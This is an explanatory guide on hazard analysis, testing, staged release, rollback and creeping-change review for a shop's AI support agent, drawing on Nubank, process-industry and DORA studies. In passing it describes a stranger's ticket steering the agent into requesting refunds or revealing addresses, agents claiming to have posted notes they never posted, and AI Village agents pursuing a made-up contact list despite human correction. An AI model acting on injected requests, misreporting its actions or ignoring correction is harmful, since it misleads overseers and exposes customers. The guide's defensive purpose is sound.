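Many organisations will eventually connect their agents to each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, even when one organisation controls them all. Errors can spread from agent to agent, messages can lose information, and agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs.

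Suppose the shop adds an agent that issues refunds when the support agent asks for them. The support agent has no permission to issue refunds, but a stranger's ticket could lead it to request one. If the refund agent treats any request from another agent as approved, the stranger gets the money. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action, so that a request never counts as proof that it was approved.

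STPA can cover this if the analyst adds the refund agent to the control structure and treats each request as a control action. The same four types then apply, and the analyst also has to ask what the receiving agent assumes.

Missing information can cause harm without an attacker. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an assistant passes on a travel request, written in ordinary prose, that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the trip starts at the head office and books the wrong flight. If the assistant had been required to fill in a form, the empty field would have stopped the booking. The shop's order numbers would need more than a form, since both agents could fill in "order number" and mean different things. The field needs a more specific name, such as "courier's parcel number", and software has to check the entry.

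Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In a public experiment called the AI Village, agents from several companies shared files while organising an event. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found it took it as evidence that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An analyst who diagrammed only the messages between these agents would have missed the shared folder.

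A second agent that checks the first is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because both can make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Customers can use their own agents to write tickets, so the shop may already have a second agent in its system that it didn't install. The shop can't inspect or switch off those agents, so in its analysis it should treat their messages like any other text from strangers.

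### Who should take part

The hazards in the courier table depend on facts that different people know. The engineer knows what each tool can reach. Someone from customer service knows that people mention hospital stays in their tickets, and someone in the warehouse knows how the courier numbers its parcels. Someone with security experience is more likely to think of the thief. At Flixborough, too, recognizing the danger in the cooling water took both a chemist's knowledge and a metals engineer's.

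The engineer who built the tool should take part but not lead. Schneider and colleagues point out that developers understand their own tools best but have an incentive to write the most permissive policy that lets the tool run smoothly. According to slides by Rausand (2005), the leader of a HAZOP chooses the team, sets the scope and starts the discussion with the guide words. The shop could give this job to someone with no stake in whether the tool goes live.

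Customers can't easily attend, so someone should speak for them. Otherwise, the team may list only losses to the shop.

### How well these methods work

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more. The extra scenarios often involved software, or accidents in which nothing had failed. In some cases, analysts examined a system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and money.

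This is encouraging, but the handbook comes from the people who developed and teach the method, and it gives few details of the comparisons. The comparisons were with other methods of hazard analysis, not with checklists, so they don't show how much STPA would add to a good checklist for an agent.

The two methods may also differ less than STPA's supporters suggest. A HAZOP team that applied "other than" to the order number could find the misdirected parcel, even though both tools work as designed. A presentation from INCOSE, a systems-engineering society, nonetheless lists only STPA for accidents in which nothing fails, and lists HAZOP among the methods for accidents that involve a failure. The team's knowledge of the courier probably matters more than its choice of method.

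If nobody on the team knows that customers can read the notes, neither method will reveal it. The diagram will show the courier's system as the last place the notes go, and the team won't find the leak however carefully they study the diagram. Before the analysis starts, the shop should therefore ask the courier which people can read the notes.

Time is another limit. An agent with 4 tools has at least 4 control actions, so considering all four types means answering at least 16 questions. An agent with 20 tools requires at least 80. That is manageable compared with the million or so possible combinations of 20 tools, but each question covers many situations, and a dangerous combination may arise in only one of them. Inexperienced analysts can also get stuck on the causal scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure meant to help them and to make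 gaps easier to find. For a small change, the shop can save time by keeping its earlier analysis and re-examining only the actions the change affects.

The model itself is the hardest part to analyse. HAZOP needs a design intent, which the model lacks. STPA requires an analyst to work out how a controller chooses its actions, but an analyst can't read a model's rules the way they could read those of a landing computer. The cautious approach is to assume that the model may take any action its tools allow, in any situation. This reveals many hazards but gives little indication of which are likely. The shop can remove some of the hazards by adding limits to the tools, such as the postcode check, and has to test how often the model causes the rest.

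## Testing the changed agent, releasing it and reversing the change

In the shop's design for the courier tool, the agent picks one of five set phrases, and software compares postcodes before posting the note. The hazard analysis showed what could still go wrong, but not how often the model would cause it. The shop can learn part of this by testing a copy of the agent, and a little more by releasing the change to a few customers first.

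### Testing the whole configuration

An engineer can test the courier tool by itself by sending it a phrase and a parcel number and checking that the note appears on the right tracking page. The free-text version would have passed this test too, because the leak occurred only when the agent also used its other tools. The tester therefore has to load everything in the proposed record into the test copy, including the instructions, permissions and model version, and then send tickets to that copy.

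The agent's existing tasks also need retesting. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which additions meant to improve a prompt made some skills better and others worse. The affected skills included keeping to a strict format and following instructions.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, had a similar experience when it changed the model behind an agent that answers "Where is my card?". Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that GPT-4.1 had, without being told to, looked up the customer's data before replying. GPT-5 did so only after they added an instruction.

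Gupta and colleagues run all their tests before moving to another model, but they don't retest the entire prompt after a small fix to one step of a procedure. Limited retesting saves time while someone is still trying out wordings. The shop should still run all its tests on the version that will go live, because narrower tests missed the harm from Anthropic's line about word limits.

### Tests from the list of hazards

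Each unsafe action in the hazard analysis becomes at least one test.

| Hazard | Test | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals another customer's address. | A ticket about a late parcel also asks for a named customer's address. | The address appears in a note or a draft. |
| It posts a note on the wrong parcel. | The shop's order 20417 and the courier's order 20417 belong to different customers. | The note lands on the other customer's parcel. |
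| It promises a note that it did not post. | The courier's test server answers with an error. | The draft tells the customer that the note is in place. |
| It posts an old instruction after a newer one. | Two tickets from one customer arrive in reverse order. | The older instruction ends up on the parcel. |

The tester should take the result from the log of tool calls and the test server wherever possible, because an agent can write that it has posted a note when it hasn't. The tester also needs to know what the right output would be, since even a thousand test inputs are little use otherwise. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) call this the oracle problem in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide. One of their remedies is to write down conditions that must always hold, such as "the parcel belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket", and have software check them on every run.

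Some results need judgement, for example whether "leave in the porch" suits what the customer asked for. Nubank uses language models as judges for such questions and tunes them on examples that three analysts have labelled. On examples held back from the tuning, four of these judges were right 73% to 89% of the time. That can be accurate enough to compare two versions over many conversations, but not to count rare failures. Even a judge that wrongly fails only 1% of good conversations will report about ten false failures in a thousand conversations that contain one real failure.

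The postcode check is ordinary code that does the same thing every time, so a few direct calls are enough to test it. One call should involve two customers in the same street, because they can share a postcode, and the check would then let a note for one reach the other's parcel. To prevent this, the shop has to compare house numbers too.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

The model may handle the same ticket well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Suppose that it fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

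(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The bound is therefore close to 3/*n*.

The same equation gives the number of trials needed to catch a failure of known frequency. To see a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once with 95% probability, the shop needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2,

which means 2,995 trials. The table assumes that the shop receives 200 delivery tickets a day.

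| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.6 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.2, or one every five days |

If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies that computers learn by trial and error, defines the bound as the failure rate at which the chance of seeing so few failures falls to a set level, which is 5% for a 95% bound. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the 95% bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%. If an engineer then fixes the fault, the count of trials starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different configuration.

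All of this depends on the trials being independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual justification, that the software starts each task afresh. The support agent meets this condition as long as it doesn't keep its notes after a ticket closes. If it keeps them for a year, one bad ticket can affect hundreds of later ones.

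Failures also tend to cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) swapped names and numbers in school maths problems to generate about 100,000 variants of each. On one problem, 82% of failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A tester who ran only the version with 1/2, even thousands of times, would have learned almost nothing about these failures.

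So 3,000 runs can be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Suppose the shop writes 100 tickets and runs each 30 times without a failure. If the outcome varies at random from run to run and the wording makes no difference, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If each wording either always works or always fails, the 29 repeats of each ticket add no information, and the bound is 3%. The right figure is probably between the two. Running 3,000 different tickets once each gives a better estimate of how often the agent fails on ordinary tickets.

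Running the same ticket repeatedly is useful when the shop is worried about that particular ticket, such as one containing a known attack. If the attack works one time in 20, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, but 59 runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) identifies two sources of error that the formula leaves out. Whoever judges the runs may be biased, and the service may drift after the test. The bound also applies only to tickets like those the testers wrote. It doesn't cover tickets written by a thief, so the shop still needs the set phrases and address checks.

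Kim and colleagues also found a way to use fewer runs, in the best case 156 times fewer than uniform sampling. Their software learns which inputs cause failures, tries more like them, and then corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. They tested it only on maths problems with small models, but the shop can use the same idea by writing 20 variants of any ticket that fails.

### Ten settings in six tests

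Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose the shop lists ten features that a test ticket may or may not have, such as an attachment, a second open order or a postcode in the text. Testing every combination would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tickets. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values, or every triple, with far fewer.

Six tests are enough for all the pairs:

| Test | Settings that are on |
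|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 6, 8, 10 |
| 6 | 4, 7, 9, 10 |

Each setting is on in test 1 and in two of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same pair. Any two settings are both on in test 1. Because their pairs differ, at least one test has the first setting on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse. Together, the two settings are on in at most four of those five tests, so at least one test has both off.

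There are ten ways to choose two tests from five, so the method works for at most ten settings. According to *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011), Katona, and also Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973 how many settings a given number of tests can cover in this way, and for five tests the maximum is four.

Tests that cover every pair of settings can still miss combinations of three. No test in the table has settings 1 and 2 on and setting 3 off. Suppose setting 1 is on when the order number also exists at the courier, setting 2 when the customer has two open orders, and setting 3 when the ticket includes a postcode. If the agent picks the wrong parcel only when the first two are on and the postcode is missing, all six tests will pass. Kuhn and colleagues give a set of 13 tests that covers every on/off combination of any three of ten settings.

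They also report how many factors it takes to trigger a failure in real software. In five systems, including medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database, a single factor triggered 17% to 68% of failures. One or two factors accounted for 62% to 97%, and up to three for 87% to 99%. No failure needed more than six. Their guide therefore warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and recommends testing larger groups of factors for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still says that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but it doesn't guarantee that such tests will find every defect.

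These findings may not hold for agents. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few factors because programs rarely branch on many conditions at once. In a sample of avionics code, 94% of the branching conditions used one or two variables. A language model has no such branches to count, and any word in its input can affect what it does. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, describes the few-factor pattern as an assumption of the method. A ticket is also hard to reduce to on/off settings, because a setting such as "contains a request for someone's address" covers a great many wordings.

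Some evidence points the other way. When a single fraction accounts for most of a model's failures on a problem, that looks much like a one-factor bug. But those problems had only a few blanks to fill in, while a help-desk ticket can contain any text. The shop can still use the six tests to get varied tickets with little effort, provided that it runs each test several times and doesn't treat a clean result as full coverage.

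### Authorising and checking the live configuration

When the tests pass, one named person authorises the release. For the courier tool, this could be the head of customer service, who will have to handle the complaints if the release goes wrong. The approval should include the hash of the reviewed configuration file, so that any later edit invalidates the approval.

Before the first live ticket, someone other than the installer confirms that the running agent is the one that the shop reviewed. Chemical plants do the same before they start up modified equipment. The person checks that:

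- the hashes of the live instructions, tool descriptions and settings match the approved file;
- the agent requests the dated model version that the shop tested;
- the courier's system accepts a note from the new key but refuses a request to cancel a delivery;
- a trial note appears in the log with its inputs;
- the switch that turns off the tool works;
- the help-desk staff know about the change.

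Such a check should run the agent as well as compare files. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Nubank, reports that trial conversations showed that a model server had no tool-call parser, the component that turns the model's output into tool calls. A live check would also have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

### Staged release

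The shop can test the new configuration on real tickets before letting it act on any. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this a shadow deployment, in which the new version runs beside the existing process and the software records its outputs without using them. A shadow copy of the support agent would read each day's tickets and choose a phrase and a parcel, and staff could compare its choices with what they would have done, without putting any parcel at risk. The shop still needs a live trial, because this test doesn't show how the courier's system responds.

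In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new configuration handles a small share of tickets first. Every team interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of companies that build language models into their products, used staged releases. Microsoft gives each release to progressively larger audiences, which it calls rings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if results get worse.

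For a small shop, a staged release catches only frequent failures. If the shop gets 200 tickets a day and sends 5% of them to the changed agent, the agent handles 20 tickets in two days. Even if none of them fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, the shop would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure. The early stages mainly limit how many customers a bad change can affect, so they can't replace the earlier tests.

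A release can also interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic avoided this with its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one. The shop should likewise let each ticket finish on the configuration it started with.

Before the release begins, the shop should decide what will stop it, because people who have put weeks into a change can easily explain away a bad sign. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had felt that something was off. A single leaked address is reason enough to stop. For delivery complaints, the shop needs a threshold, such as twice the usual number in a week, because one complaint about a late parcel means little. AWS recommends rolling software back automatically when quality falls below a set threshold, and manually in unusual cases.

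Most experience with staged release comes from software that doesn't choose its own actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run networks and IT systems, and finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults but much less for agents that change configurations.

### How Nubank tests and releases changes

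Nubank's card-delivery agent does a similar job to the support agent. It reads a customer's profile, checks where a card is, and can order a replacement. Its instructions, procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory each have a version number, so the team can assemble a new configuration from known versions of these parts.

A new version first goes through test conversations, some real and some simulated. If its scores are at least as good as the current version's, the bank releases it to between 1% and 5% of traffic. Staff then watch four measures:

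- the self-service rate, the share of problems that customers solve without a human;
- a satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not;
- the rate at which the agent hands conversations to people;
- the error rate.

Nubank released ten variants of the card agent this way, each starting at 1% of traffic. Compared with earlier versions, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29. Much of the gain may have come from the agent's added abilities, because the baseline could only search help articles and pass customers to a person. Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise satisfaction by sending every hard case to a human, which is a good reason to track self-service as well.

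None of the four measures would reveal the leak that worries the shop. If a thief got another customer's address, the case would count as a problem solved without a human, and the thief may well recommend the service. The shop also needs to measure harm, for example by counting the notes whose address doesn't match the ticket.

By November 2026, Nubank was screening changes with simulated customers before any live trial. Language models play the customers, and software returns invented results for the agent's tool calls. The team sets the pass mark in advance and runs the old and new versions under the same conditions. Alcobaça and colleagues tested four revisions of a card-management agent and measured how often each version handed customers to a person unnecessarily. The original did so in 22.4% of conversations. Three revisions were worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the fourth was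 better, at 16.0%.

The same method showed in detail how a change of model affected the agent. In simulation, the open model Qwen3.5 left fewer conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2, the model then in use, but it failed an information-retrieval test 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. An average over all the tests would have partly hidden this. The team revised the prompt until that failure became less common, then ran a live trial in which self-service rose by 8.82 points with no clear change in satisfaction.

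Simulated customers are not very realistic. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for real customers. Nubank's experts correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations from the text alone. Alcobaça and colleagues report a high correlation (0.74) between simulated and real scores, but they compared only four versions, and the simulation ranked the middle two in the wrong order. Such a simulation is safer for rejecting bad versions than for predicting how well a good one will do. It also does not test the real systems behind the tools or any lasting effects on them.

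Simulation is fast, however. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, so 3,000 would take about five hours.

### Temporary and emergency changes

If the shop wants the courier tool only for Christmas, the courier key can expire automatically on 6 January. The instruction that mentions the tool has to expire at the same time, or the agent may keep promising notes it can't post.

When the temporary change expires, the shop should remove it from the current configuration rather than restore the configuration from before Christmas. Restoring the old file would also undo any fixes the shop had made since, much as an xAI update brought back instructions that Grok no longer used. Removing a tool is also a change, so the shop should test the agent without it before the expiry date. Anyone who wants to keep the tool longer should ask for a new review, in which reviewers can consider how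 the trial went.

In an emergency, people act first and review afterwards. The shop could use these rules:

1. Anyone on the help desk may switch off a tool or the whole agent at once, and then tells the person on call.
2. Only the person on call may make an urgent change that gives the agent more freedom, after checking it against the forbidden combinations.
3. Every emergency change goes into the record within an hour, with the reason.
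4. A full review follows by the end of the next working day. If nobody has finished it by then, software removes any extra freedom. A tool that someone switched off stays off.

The time limits are only examples, and a hospital or a bank might want shorter ones.

Even switching something off needs a later review. If a member of staff turns off the courier tool at noon, some customers will already have received replies that promise a note, and someone has to find those customers.

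### What rollback cannot undo

To roll back, the shop has to keep the whole previous configuration ready to run, with credentials that still work and a model version the vendor still offers. AWS recommends testing this every quarter, because a team may otherwise discover during an incident that rollback doesn't work.

Even a perfect rollback changes only what the agent does next.

| What remains | Why the old configuration doesn't fix it | What staff can do |
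|---|---|---|
| Messages and notes already sent | People may have read them or acted on them. | Ask the courier to delete the notes, and warn the customers affected. |
| Altered records | The old configuration reads the altered data. | Restore the earlier values from a log. |
| Memory | The old configuration reads notes that the new one wrote. | Delete every note written since the release. |
| Actions still in a queue | The courier's system may post them later. | Cancel the queue before rolling back. |

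Before restoring a record that the agent changed, staff have to check whether anyone has edited it since. Suppose the agent wrongly changed a customer's address on Monday, and the customer corrected it on Tuesday, adding her new flat number. If staff restore the address from before the agent's change on Wednesday, they erase her correction. The software should also mark each note in the agent's memory with the configuration that wrote it, or staff won't know which notes to delete.

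Rollback can also make an action happen twice. For example, the new configuration may issue a refund, and the old one may then pick up the same ticket and issue it again. Models sometimes retry a call when the result is unclear, so Gupta and colleagues require every tool that takes an action to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. A unique number for each refund, included in every request for it, would let the payment system ignore the second request.

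A delay makes some actions reversible. If the shop's software held each courier note for 30 minutes before posting it, staff could cancel a bad batch before any customer or driver saw it, though the delay would also make a few notes reach the driver too late. No delay or rollback can take back an address that a thief has already read, so the shop should put most of its effort into preventing such leaks.

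### A release plan for the courier tool

The shop's plan fits on one page.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent may post one of five set phrases to the courier. Software compares postcode and house number first. |
| Authorised by | The head of customer service, by name, for the configuration file with the stated hash. |
| Tests | 3,000 different invented tickets, once each. Twenty attack tickets, 59 runs each. Direct calls to the address check. All earlier tests again. |
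| Pass mark | No note on a wrong parcel, no private details in a note or an unrelated draft, and no fall in the earlier tests. |
| Check before start | A colleague who did not install the tool compares the live agent with the approved file and posts one trial note. |
| Shadow | Seven days on all tickets, with no notes posted. Staff review the choices. |
| Stage 1 | 5% of tickets for two days. Staff read every note. |
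| Stage 2 | 25% of tickets for seven days. Staff read every note. |
| Full release | All tickets, with a daily list of notes beside the tickets they came from. |
| Stop at once if | One note reaches the wrong parcel or contains anything except a set phrase, or logging fails. |
| Pause and review if | Delivery complaints reach twice their usual weekly number. |
| Who may stop it | Anyone on the help desk. |
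| Rollback | Switch off the tool, cancel waiting notes, and restore the previous file. The engineer has practised this on the test copy. |
| Clean-up | Delete wrong notes through the courier, phone the customers affected, and correct any reply that promised a note. |
| Expiry | The courier key and its instruction stop working on 6 January. |

At Nubank's speed, the 4,180 runs on invented tickets would take about seven hours. The shadow week covers 1,400 real tickets, so if every choice is right, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong choices is about 0.2%. The 350 tickets of stage 2 give a weaker bound of 0.9%, but they also test the courier's system and the drivers. These bounds apply to ordinary customers in an ordinary month. In December there will be more parcels, more gifts to other people's addresses and perhaps a slower courier, so staff should keep reading the daily list until the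 trial ends.

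## Changes that accumulate, and the cost of reviewing them

The shop's release plan covers one change. Over a year the shop may approve dozens, each after a sound review, and end up with an agent that nobody would have approved if all the changes had been proposed at once. Process engineers call this creeping change and hold regular reviews to find it. Those reviews take staff time, and heavy review can slow an organisation down without making it safer.

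### Creeping change in the process industries

*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes creeping change as an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed but add up to a significant one. One of its examples is the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks had increased fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year. Staff considered each leak a low risk, and nobody analysed the trend. Another example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Many workers were in temporary trailers close to the equipment that failed. The refinery had put trailers there during maintenance for 30 years, and nobody had questioned the practice.

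In these cases people didn't see a change that needed reviewing. But reviewed changes can accumulate too. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) covers plants with many approved modifications, especially where it is unclear how the modifications interact.

CCHAZID is a workshop in which engineers, managers, operators and maintenance staff go through a list of keywords and questions about equipment, processes, staffing and ageing. They discuss what has changed and what could go wrong as a result, then assign follow-up work. The workshop takes about a day, whereas updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks.

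Goff and Holroyd tried the method at three energy sites. At a power station, they examined a steam system that had developed problems because the station was using it more often than its designers intended. A gas terminal had recently updated its HAZOP, but the workshop still found problems caused by changes meant to solve other problems. They also found a safety study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. These findings are useful, but three pilots can't show how many accidents the method prevents.

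The energy company E.ON has since adapted the method with Britain's Health and Safety Executive. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes a heat detector that staff had moved away from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept triggering it. The manufacturer had advised on the new position. Workshop participants pointed out that the detector might now miss a real fire and asked for an independent assessment.

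In E.ON's version, the team did not further discuss changes that had gone through management of change, because it assumed that the earlier review had dealt with the risks. The template includes a question about whether changes are concentrated in one part of the system, but a team that skips every approved change could easily miss their combined effect.

OSHA also requires American plants to have a team update and revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it matches the current process. The team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The employer keeps the original analysis and every update for the life of the process, so a later team can see what the first one assumed.

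*Effective revalidation of risk assessments* reports that repeating a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) reveals fewer and fewer new risks once a unit has had at least two. It therefore recommends a "Delta HAZOP", which concentrates on what has changed since the last study.

### Four approvals

Suppose that the shop's staff originally decide and pay every refund. Over the next year, the shop approves four changes.

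| Month | Change | Reason for approval | Most the agent can pay in a day by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The agent prepares refunds of up to £10 for late parcels, and staff approve each one. | A person still decides. | £0 |
| May | The agent pays these refunds itself. Staff read the full list the next morning. | Staff had approved almost every request, and a mistake costs at most £10. | £2,000 |
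| August | The limit rises to £40. | The daily list shows few mistakes, and staff would notice a bad run within a day. | £8,000 |
| November | Staff read one refund in 20. | Reading the whole list takes an hour a day and rarely finds anything. | £8,000 |

The last column assumes 200 delivery tickets a day and one refund per ticket.

Each reason was sensible at the time. In November, the reviewer saw that the tool and the limit were the same as in August, and that the change would save an hour a day. But the August approval had relied on staff reading the list.

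A thief can now claim £40 refunds for parcels that arrived on time. If staff pick the refunds they read at random, the chance that they read at least one of *n* false claims is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

The thief can collect 13 refunds, worth £520, before that chance passes 50%. It takes 59 refunds, worth £2,360, to reach 95%. Even then, a false claim about a late parcel looks much like a true one.

The low number of mistakes was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It came from months when a false claim earned £10 and somebody read every refund, so it is a poor guide to how many people will make false claims for £40 when hardly anyone is checking.

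A check for forbidden combinations could have flagged the change in May, when the agent first paid out money by itself. The August and November changes add no capability. One alters an amount and the other alters what staff do each morning.

### Comparing each change with the original design

The reviewer needs to compare each proposal with the last version, to see what this change does, and with the original design, to see how far the agent has moved from it. In November, the comparison with the original design would have read: "A person used to decide every refund. The agent will now pay up to £40 to people who report a late parcel, and nobody will read 95% of the payments." The head of customer service would probably have refused that if it had come as a single request.

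Numerical thresholds need the same treatment. Suppose a change needs a full review only if it increases the possible daily loss by more than 25%. Four increases of 25% multiply the possible loss by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, and ten by about 9.3, all without a full review. The shop can prevent this by also setting a limit on the total increase since the original design.

The original design will eventually become outdated, and a list of every difference from it will be too long to read. The shop can then choose a newer configuration as its reference, but only after someone has reviewed that configuration as a whole. If every approved version automatically became the reference, each comparison would show only the latest small change.

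### Reopening old approvals

The shop needs whole-configuration reviews more often than every five years, since an agent can change more in a month than a plant does in a year. It could hold one every three months, or after ten changes if that comes sooner. Several of E.ON's workshop questions adapt well:

| Question about an energy site | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Are changes concentrated in one part of the system? | Has the same tool or safeguard changed several times? |
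| Are the drawings up to date? | Does the running agent match its record? |
| What proportion of alarms do people ignore? | How many warnings do staff dismiss without reading them? |
| Are there false trips or overrides? | Which checks has someone switched off because they kept blocking harmless work? |
| Has the site lost knowledge as staff left? | Does anyone still know why each safeguard is there? |

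Unlike E.ON's team, the shop should include changes it has already approved. It can finish by asking whether it would approve the whole agent if somebody proposed it today.

Permissions can also be set to expire unless someone renews them. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of the software company Immuta, argues that an agent should not keep broad access just because it might need that access again. He adds that agents can make permissions harder to track than employees do, because one agent may work for several people with different rights and pass tasks to other agents. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he gives no figures.

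A permission with an expiry date lapses if nobody remembers to renew it. The shop should warn staff a week beforehand so that the agent doesn't fail during a busy day. It should also ask for evidence at each renewal, such as how often the agent used the permission, or staff will start renewing permissions out of habit. Only permissions should expire this way, because if an approval gate or a spending limit expired, forgetting to renew it would give the agent more freedom.

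Some approvals need another look before they expire, so the shop can record with each one who is responsible for it, what it relies on and which events should reopen it. For the August approval, the shop might record that the £40 limit relies on staff reading every refund, and that it must reconsider the approval if staff stop doing so, if refunds double in a month, or if the model changes. The November proposal would then have reopened the August decision, and the reviewer would have considered the two together.

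### Whether approval boards make changes safer

People who find a review too slow will start to avoid it or treat it as a formality. Much of the evidence on this concerns the change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that approves software releases.

DORA, a research programme now part of Google that surveys software professionals, tested two views of such boards in its *State of DevOps 2019*. Supporters of formal approval said it made software more stable, while critics said lighter approval gave faster feedback and better results. DORA asked respondents about both kinds of approval and compared the answers with how well their organisations delivered software.

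In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are more likely to fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, had earlier reported that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery, and had no correlation with the failure rate.

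The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains that DORA's performance groups combine speed with stability, and that low performers take months to put a change into service. A board that causes delay can therefore push a team towards that group without causing any failures. It is also uncertain whether boards cause poor performance or result from it. DORA itself says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would make boards more common where software was already unreliable.

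The result for failure rates is more relevant to safety, but it depends on what people report. According to LaunchDarkly's *Top 3 takeaways from the State of DevOps 2019 report*, survey respondents reported what percentage of changes failed in the main application they worked on, so they could not have counted a leak that nobody had noticed.

*Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Of these changes, 1.6% caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

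Major changes are more complex, so their higher failure rate doesn't prove the boards were useless. Some proposers may also have fixed or withdrawn weak changes before the meeting. The FCA still questions how much assurance the boards gave. It agrees with DORA that small, frequent releases go better, but it found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, which is a reason to improve the review process before abandoning it.

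### When changes outnumber reviewers

AI tools now help people write changes faster. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. RedMonk (2025) notes that AI use in that survey was associated with higher output, a reversal from the year before, but still with less stable software.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

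| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares start from the same months as the rise in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

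The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study covers one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools, and developers chose when to adopt them.

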